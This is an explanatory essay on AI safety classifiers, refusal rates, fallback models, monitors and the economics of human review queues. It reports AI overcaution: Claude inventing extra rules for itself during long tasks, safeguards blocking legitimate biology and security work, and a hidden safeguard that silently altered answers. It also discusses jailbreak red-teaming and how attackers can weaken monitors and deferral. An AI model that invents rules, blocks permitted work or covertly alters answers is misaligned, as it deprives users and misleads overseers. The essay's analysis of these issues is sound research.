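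Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent with the new design. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured it themselves, it refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. One likely reason the rebuilt version refused less is its stricter threshold. In 2025 the designers allowed up to 5 percent false alarms on single questions from a public collection of chats, whereas the rebuilt version had a limit of 0.1 percent on the same collection.

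The security result is good, but it rests on few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average. If the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12 percent of the time. The data can't show whether the final system is more secure than the two designs in the middle rows. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme for the two-stage design without a probe also produced none, but experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

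An average refusal rate over all traffic also does not show which users are refused most often. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues had earlier found more false refusals on questions about chemistry. If 1 percent of queries concerned chemistry and all the refusals fell among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean that 5 percent of chemistry queries were refused.

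### Falling back to a weaker model

An operator may let its classifiers intervene more often when doing so disrupts users less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers flag possible misuse, the user gets an answer from an older, less capable model instead of a refusal. According to an Anthropic launch statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved this fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of queries, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects, including cybersecurity.

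Anthropic deliberately accepted false refusals in biology when it launched Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon and that the classifiers couldn't yet tell harmful questions from harmless ones precisely enough. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The new classifier still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

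Some specialists still can't use the model for their work. Anthropic warns on a help page that a large fraction of questions in virology, toxicology and drug design may fall back, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. In its September system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the new version's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic also reports that the underlying model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Most of the false refusals therefore probably come from the separate classifiers and the thresholds people set for them.

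Users can complain about a refusal only if they notice it. For its first two days, Fable 5 had a further safeguard that could alter its answers to some questions about language-model research without telling the user. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew it after protests and admitted that hiding it had been a mistake. The changelog in Anthropic's system card confirms that such requests now cause a visible fallback. The executive quoted in the Infobae article also described "excess caution", in which Claude invents extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. This behaviour doesn't trigger a classifier, so it wouldn't appear in a count of fallbacks.

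A false refusal can interrupt legitimate security work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security weaknesses in his own product. Claude found one, but the safeguards stopped it while it was fixing the problem. He could have applied for an exemption, but he would have had to send proof of identity, wait several working days and give up special terms on data storage. He also points out that criminals can use freely available models with the safeguards removed. This is a single angry account, so it does not show how common such cases are.

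Anthropic also runs a monitor that blocks nothing. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after answering and flags suspicious ones for later investigation. On Fable 5, the monitor caught 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 percent, twenty times the 0.05 percent of queries that the 2026 filter would have refused. Users don't notice a false flag, so the company can tolerate more of them, but a million harmless conversations would yield 10,000 false flags for a person or another system to check. How many of the flags are genuine depends on how common misuse is.

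### The case against paying for robustness

All these operators accept some attacks and spend their money on things other than making a classifier resist every small change. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should do the same, because attacks are unlikely or cheaper measures can deal with them.

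They compare the expected losses of an ordinary and a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a company gives up for robustness, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The comparison assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

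p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z.

The left side is the loss from attacks that robustness prevents, and the right side is the loss from the extra ordinary errors. The paper's simplified formula omits a z, but this version follows from the paper's definitions. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes z = A · p. For a model that is 95 percent accurate, with attacks making up 1 percent of its inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05 percent accurate.

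Few robust models come close to that. The adversarially trained network that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 labelled 84.8 percent of clean photographs correctly. If an ordinary network gets 95 percent right, the robust one is 10.2 points less accurate, and attacks would have to make up nearly 11 percent of all inputs to justify using it. Even that figure generously assumes that robust models stop attacks, when about half of the photographs in the test were vulnerable. Raff and colleagues estimate that adversarial training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as usual.

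The result changes quickly when attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm, the same robust network reduces total harm once about one input in 830 is an attack. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a loan that the system approves by mistake. An honest customer may repay it, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad.

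Their second argument concerns how attacks happen. They rate attacks by people who know everything about a model as impractical in most cases, since anyone who could steal its parameters could usually do damage more easily. Attacks by people with partial or no knowledge are the only kind they call realistic. For these they recommend measures outside the model:

- requiring an account, a credit card or a key before anyone can send inputs,
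- adding hand-written rules,
- retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working,
- having people check a random sample of the model's decisions.

In one of Raff and colleagues' cases, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by using stolen photographs and faked video to fool its face recognition. To prevent such fraud, they recommend a change outside the model, having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, rather than a more robust face classifier.

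The phishing record supports part of this. An estimated 200 suspicious pages among at least 200,000 make up no more than 0.1 percent of inputs, and training against small pixel changes doesn't address most of the tricks they used. But 0.1 percent is close to one in 830, so if a missed phishing page does a hundred times the harm of an ordinary error, a defence that worked against such tricks might or might not be worthwhile. The estimate also leaves out every attack that the detector confidently passed. The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would cover these. If analysts examined 1,000 randomly chosen pages that the software had allowed and found no attack, the operator could be 95 percent confident that attacks made up less than about 0.3 percent of allowed pages.

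Facebook's layers are a good example of the cheaper measures, but without error rates we can't tell whether such measures are enough. Identity checks for Claude users are another example, and the engineer's complaint shows that they also burden legitimate users. Raff and colleagues concede that their measures can cause users extra trouble but don't quantify it, so their comparison accounts for the drawbacks of robustness more fully than those of the alternatives.

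Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and other targets where an attacker stands to gain a great deal, and for companies whose models other businesses build on. Anthropic's filters fall among these exceptions. A filter that refuses 500 harmless queries in a million is worth having if it stops one request that would do more harm than those 500 refusals. A request for help with a biological weapon could easily do that much harm, but a spam message is much less likely to.

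Raff and colleagues also expect attackers to turn to the model once other routes become harder. Some people who attacked Anthropic's prototype already used other language models to help them, which makes attacks easier. A company that decides against robustness today would therefore have to repeat its random checks to find out when that decision is no longer right.

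## Cost models and studies of human reviewers

When attacks are rare, reviewers spend most of their time on legitimate inputs, even if the system refuses few of them. Let N be the number of inputs a day, p the share of them that are attacks, d the share of attacks on which the system abstains, and f the false refusal rate. The review queue then receives

N · [ p·d + (1 − p)·f ]

inputs a day, and the share of these that are attacks is

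p·d / [ p·d + (1 − p)·f ].

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 0.1 percent are attacks. The system catches 90 percent of the attacks, so 900 go to the review queue. The other 100 get an ordinary label, and no reviewer sees them. With a false refusal rate of 1 percent, 9,990 legitimate inputs join the 900 attacks. If each review takes three minutes, the 10,890 reviews fill about 68 eight-hour shifts. The table shows how this changes with the false refusal rate.

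| False refusal rate | Inputs in the queue per day | Share that are attacks | Eight-hour shifts | Reviews per attack in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,800 | 0.9% | 630 | 112 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 68 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 12 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 6 | 1.1 |

The top row is realistic for photographs, since most of the abstaining systems that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 refused about a tenth of clean images. The outlier class refused 40 percent of clean images to catch 70 percent of attacks, and would need about 2,500 shifts a day here.

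At a false refusal rate of 1 percent, a better detection rate hardly affects the workload. Catching all 1,000 attacks instead of 900 would lengthen the queue by less than 1 percent, while cutting false refusals to 0.1 percent would save 56 shifts. Further cuts would save much less, because attacks would then make up nearly half of the queue. People who monitor computer networks have long known about this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

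The workload is also proportional to the time per review. At 30 seconds each, the 68 shifts would shrink to 11, and at 15 minutes they would grow to 340.

### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 began the study of abstention based on confidence, according to Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*. Let e be the chance that the model's label for an input is wrong, H the harm from a wrong label, and c the cost of abstaining. Labelling the input has an expected cost of e·H, so the system should abstain when

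e > c / H.

If a wrong label does 100 units of harm and a review costs 2 units, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 2 percent. ATRO assigns a fixed cost to each refusal, which leads to the same rule.

Chow's rule suits a reviewer who is always right. If the reviewer also errs, with probability r, a review costs c + r·H on average, and the system should refer the input when

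e·H > c + r·H, or e > c / H + r.

With a reviewer error rate of 5 percent, the threshold rises from 2 to 7 percent. Even if reviews were free, the system should classify an input itself when the reviewer is more likely to err than the model.

Both rules require the true chance of error, but a classifier only estimates it, and an attacker can lower that estimate. A detector or null class provides separate evidence. The chance that an input it flags is an attack equals the share of attacks in the queue.

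In the invented service, that share is 8.3 percent, barely above the 7 percent threshold. If the model mislabelled every flagged attack and correctly labelled every flagged legitimate input, reviewing the queue would be worthwhile only at a false refusal rate below about 1.2 percent. At 1 percent, accepting the model's labels would cause 90,000 units of harm a day. The reviews would cost 21,780 units, and the reviewers' mistakes, mostly on legitimate inputs, would add 54,450.

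A service can also refuse everything it flags without any review, as the filters on language models do. That would stop all 900 attacks but block 9,990 legitimate inputs. Let L be the harm from blocking one legitimate input, while a missed attack still does 100 units of harm. Refusing everything flagged does 9,990·L units of harm. Reviewing costs 21,780 units for the reviewers' time, and adds 4,500 units of harm from the attacks they let through and about 500·L from the legitimate inputs they block. Automatic refusal therefore has the lower total when L is below about 2.8, so reviews are worth paying for only if blocking a legitimate input does noticeably more harm than a review costs.

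### Setting the price, the budget or the reliability

An operator who knows what a review costs can work out how many inputs to refer. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a way to do this on 15 public two-class data sets in which one class was rarer than the other, such as fraud among card payments or failures among truck parts. They combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of correcting their probabilities, and ran each combination ten times on each data set, for a total of 3,150 runs.

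Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. The system sets aside some labelled examples and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. It then finds the value q that about 90 percent of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, it scores each possible label the same way, and the set contains every label whose score is at most q. As long as new inputs resemble the examples set aside, the set contains the true label about 90 percent of the time. With two possible labels, the system uses the label if the set contains exactly one, and a person decides if it contains both or neither.

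Prediction sets that contain the true label 90 percent of the time overall can still miss it for most cases of a rare class. If only one payment in 580 is fraudulent, for example, the sets can reach 90 percent without ever including the label "fraud" for a fraudulent payment. Across the 15 data sets, the prediction sets contained the true label for only 30.5 percent of rare cases. Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate q for each class, raised this to 92.2 percent.

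The human workload could be large. On data about air-pressure systems in Scania trucks, the method sent 34.1 percent of cases to technicians, although only 1.7 percent were failures. Even if every failure had been among the cases sent, technicians would have checked about 20 cases for each failure. Singh and colleagues still report expected breakdown costs 65.3 percent lower than with a cost-based threshold that never abstains.

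The break-even review cost is the reduction in error costs per input divided by the share of inputs that the system refers to reviewers. For the invented queue with 1 percent false refusals, it is 8.3 per review with perfect reviewers and 3.3 with reviewers who err 5 percent of the time. In the experiments, where a false alarm cost 1, the break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed rare case rose from 5 to 50. The savings persisted as long as reviewers erred on fewer than 18 percent of cases.

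The size of the savings is uncertain because the published figures conflict. With a missed case costing 10 and a review costing 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313 per input, 38.6 percent less than the 0.510 for the threshold that never abstains. But their summary of the same methods lists that threshold's cost as 0.340, which would make the reduction only 8 percent. A different review cost can't explain the discrepancy, because a threshold that never abstains sends nothing to review. The summary also lists a cost of 0.021 for their own method, which refers 71.9 percent of inputs. That is possible only if reviews cost almost nothing.

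An operator may instead have a fixed number of reviewers and want to get the most correct labels from them. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) consider a classifier that gives each input a probability p of belonging to the positive class. The system labels an input negative if p is below a lower threshold and positive if p is above an upper one. It sends the rest to a reviewer, who is assumed to be always right. A review then prevents an error with probability min(p, 1 − p), so the operator should review the inputs with p closest to one half.

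They simulated 10,000 inputs at a time, with most probabilities near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured the results with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the system finds most positives and raises few false alarms. Reviewing up to 20 percent of inputs gave an F1 of at most about 0.93, and each additional review helped less than the one before.

They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of pairs reviewed, using scores from a real system that matches duplicate records. However, they did not have the correct answers for these pairs and calculated the F1 by assuming that the system's probabilities were accurate, so a confidently wrong system would have looked just as good.

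Some operators must reach a stated reliability and want to know how much review it takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Sixteen agents each answered the same 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent also stated its confidence. If an agent's answers above a confidence threshold make up a share k of the cases and are right with probability a, and reviewers are right with probability h on the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

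R = k·a + (1 − k)·h.

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the researchers could be 95 percent confident that its reliability was at least 76 percent. Because a threshold might do well on the first half by luck, they aimed 5 points higher there. Across the targets they tried, 95 percent of thresholds qualified with this margin and only 46 percent without it.

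Two agents with nearly the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of the cases in the first half correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it met its target only when every case went to a reviewer.

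No clinician reviewed the referred cases in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time, so no arrangement could exceed 90 percent reliability. Some results depend heavily on this assumption. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right on 67.7 percent of the cases it referred, but GPT-5.6 Luna would qualify only if they were right on at least 89.0 percent of its referrals.

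None of these experiments includes an attacker. Singh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the earlier examples, and an attacker has good reason to send inputs that do not. The other two methods rely on the classifier's confidence, which an attacker would try to raise. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, that input is among the last that Muric and Minton's rule would send to a reviewer. These cost models are useful for planning the ordinary workload, but they are of little use for predicting how many attacks the reviewers will see.

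### Learning when a person would do better

A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer. Learning to defer accounts for this by training the system on records of what each got right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the classifier an extra output that means "ask the expert". This output works like a null class, but it is trained on cases the expert got right instead of on adversarial inputs.

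Let p_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, p_d the probability that it gives to deferring, and m the expert's answer. When consulting the expert is free, the training loss for one example is

−log p_y − 1{ m = y } · log p_d,

where 1{ m = y } is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the classifier for the correct label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only where the expert would have been right.

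For example, suppose that among many similar scans, 70 percent are healthy and 30 percent show a tumour, and that the expert is right on 90 percent of them. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "healthy", "tumour" and deferring are in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. Deferring has the highest probability, so the system asks the expert. If the expert were right on only 60 percent of such scans, the system would answer "healthy" instead. This is the rule for a fallible reviewer with a review cost of zero.

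Mao treats abstention as a special case of learning to defer, with one expert and a constant cost. The general method needs a record of each expert's answers on many examples, which operators often lack. Mozannar and Sontag tested it partly with real human labels and partly with simulated experts. Few of these studies consider an adversary, though Montreuil and colleagues did attack a router.

An expert's accuracy on ordinary inputs may also be a poor guide to their accuracy on adversarial ones. If altered images look normal to a person, the expert may classify them correctly even when the model fails completely. The system can learn this only if its training data include such images and the expert's answers to them.

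### When reviewers run out of time

The rules so far let the system refer every input for which a review is worthwhile. With a fixed staff, the system should instead rank inputs by how much a review would help and refer them in that order until the reviewers' time runs out. The effective threshold is then the benefit of reviewing the last input they reach.

Ten reviewers who take three minutes per case can handle 1,600 cases a day. They would see about 132 of the 900 attacks if they picked cases at random from the invented queue of 10,890, and all 900 if a perfect ranking put the attacks first. The operator must then decide what to do with the other 9,290 inputs. Accepting the model's labels for them would let through any attacks they contain, while refusing them would block mostly legitimate inputs.

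Workload limits have to cover short periods, because a reviewer can't handle 600 cases on Monday to make up for a quiet week. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and sets a maximum for each reviewer in each batch. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud data set for testing such methods, adds absences and unequal workloads. If a team of ten may review 5 percent of a batch of 10,000 cases, each member handles 50 on average. In the version with unequal workloads, the individual limits vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10.

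According to Singh and colleagues, reviewers can keep up only if the number of inputs referred per day is smaller than the number of reviewers multiplied by the cases each can finish in a day. With 69 reviewers, the invented service can handle 11,040 cases a day, slightly more than the 10,890 it receives. If the false refusal rate rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, perhaps because a new camera makes pictures look unusual, 11,889 inputs arrive each day and the backlog grows by 849 a day. They suggest that the system then accept a weaker guarantee so that it refers fewer inputs.

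*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for deciding when a language model should refer a question to experts, given a queue that changes from moment to moment. The experts are always right. Each wrong answer, each referral, and each round that a question waits has a cost. The best policy refers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the extra waiting the referral causes.

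The threshold therefore rises with the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a review costs 2, and each round of waiting costs 0.1. If the experts finish one question every two rounds on average, a question that joins an empty queue takes about two rounds. This adds 0.2 to the cost of review, so the threshold is 2.2 percent. A question behind 99 others takes about 200 rounds, which adds 20 and raises the threshold to 22 percent. This calculation assumes that nothing else joins the queue, but the full rule also counts the delay to later questions. An attacker who fills the queue therefore makes the system accept answers that it would otherwise have referred to the experts.

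The system must also learn how reliable the model's confidence is, but it finds out whether an answer was right only after it refers the question and an expert deals with it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that takes them at face value will stop referring such questions and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as correct answers accumulate. The extra cost compared with a system that knew the accuracies from the start grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided that the accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold.

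The proof assumes that questions keep coming from the same source. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses a related gap, noting that most earlier methods learn each reviewer's abilities beforehand from stored data. Its method learns them during operation, under long-run limits on workload.

### Missing attacks because they are rare

Most of these models use a fixed error rate for reviewers, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiments on it, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

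Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30 percent for radiologists and up to 95 percent for baggage screeners at work. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, since tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see.

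Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study what changes the size of the effect. They describe a consistent earlier finding that people do not become worse at telling targets from other things. They demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two apart as

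d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Consider a reviewer who misses 7 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 7 percent of legitimate inputs, which gives a d′ of about 2.95. If d′ stays the same but the reviewer becomes more cautious and misses 30 percent of attacks, false alarms fall to about 0.8 percent.

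Caution about raising alarms is reasonable if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, because most alarms would be false, but it is a bad policy if a missed attack does far more harm.

The effect gives operators a second reason to reduce false refusals. In the invented service, attacks make up 47 percent of the queue at a false refusal rate of 0.1 percent, and 8.3 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If reviewers miss 7 percent of attacks in the shorter queue and 30 percent in the longer one, they find 837 attacks in the shorter queue and 630 in the longer. They do nearly six times as much work on the longer queue and stop 207 fewer attacks. The 30 percent miss rate comes from an experiment with even rarer targets, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that misses can reach 40 percent when targets appear in up to a tenth of pictures.

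An overall error rate would not show this. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of the attacks in the long queue and makes no other mistakes errs on only 2.5 percent of cases, far below the limit of 18 percent that Singh and colleagues found. But every one of those errors is a missed attack, which is the more harmful kind. With a review cost of 2 and a harm of 100, using such a reviewer is still worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2.9 percent. However, the reviewer stops only 70 percent of the attacks they see, so an operator who counted on 95 percent would be badly mistaken.

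### What helps reviewers find rare attacks

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the low-prevalence effect was larger when people were told whether each answer was right, or appeared only then. One explanation is that people learn from this feedback how rare the targets are. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets. Reviewers of refused inputs may seldom learn that they missed an attack, so it's hard to predict which way they would shift.

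Most remedies that seem obvious have not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues tried slower responses and pairs of searchers, among other changes. The only change that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback into long periods with few targets and no feedback, but this also increased false alarms. The evidence on slower responses is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which an enforced delay reduced the shift.

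Operators could copy the successful method by adding known attacks to the queue. Raising the share of attacks in the long queue from 8.3 to 50 percent all day would take 9,090 test cases and increase the work from 68 to 125 shifts. Short bursts would need far fewer test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve the detection of cancers beyond what two separate readings achieved.

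A second reading doubles the review work. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of attacks and err independently, 9 percent of attacks will get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because subtle attacks are hard for both reviewers to spot and the rarity of attacks makes both less willing to flag one.

### Fatigue and trust in the model's answer

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch a company's network for intrusions, have a queue much like the one in the invented service. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95 percent and leave analysts with hundreds or thousands of false alarms to check. If this means that 95 percent of alarms are false, even a fairly good detector can produce that figure. When 0.1 percent of inputs are attacks and the detector catches 90 percent of them, a false refusal rate of 1.7 percent is enough.

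*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines alert fatigue as a state in which the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false positive rate or the decline in decision quality exceeds what a particular centre can tolerate. A manager can use this definition to notice the problem, but not to predict how many mistakes an analyst will make after six hours. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue probably raises reviewers' error rate over a long shift, though their cost model holds that rate constant.

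There is little experimental evidence to fill this gap. *Cry Wolf* describes a platform and a set of real alarms for controlled tests of analysts, built because few quantitative experiments had been published. Six years later, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work for lack of resources and ethics approval. The phishing analysts who handled about 300 uncertain pages a day are a real example of such work, but their review times and error rates have not been published.

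Reviewers may also trust the model too much, which Chatrath and colleagues cite as a central way human review fails. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Over-reliance is particularly harmful under attack, because the attacker has chosen the model's answer. Suppose a reviewer accepts the displayed label without checking in a fifth of cases and errs 5 percent of the time in the rest. The error rate on attacked inputs is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 percent, nearly five times the 5 percent rate without the suggestion. On legitimate inputs, where the model is usually right, the same habit reduces errors and saves time, so an operator who measures reviewers only on ordinary cases would conclude that the suggestion helps. Hiding the label until the reviewer has answered avoids the problem and still lets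 the operator compare the two answers.
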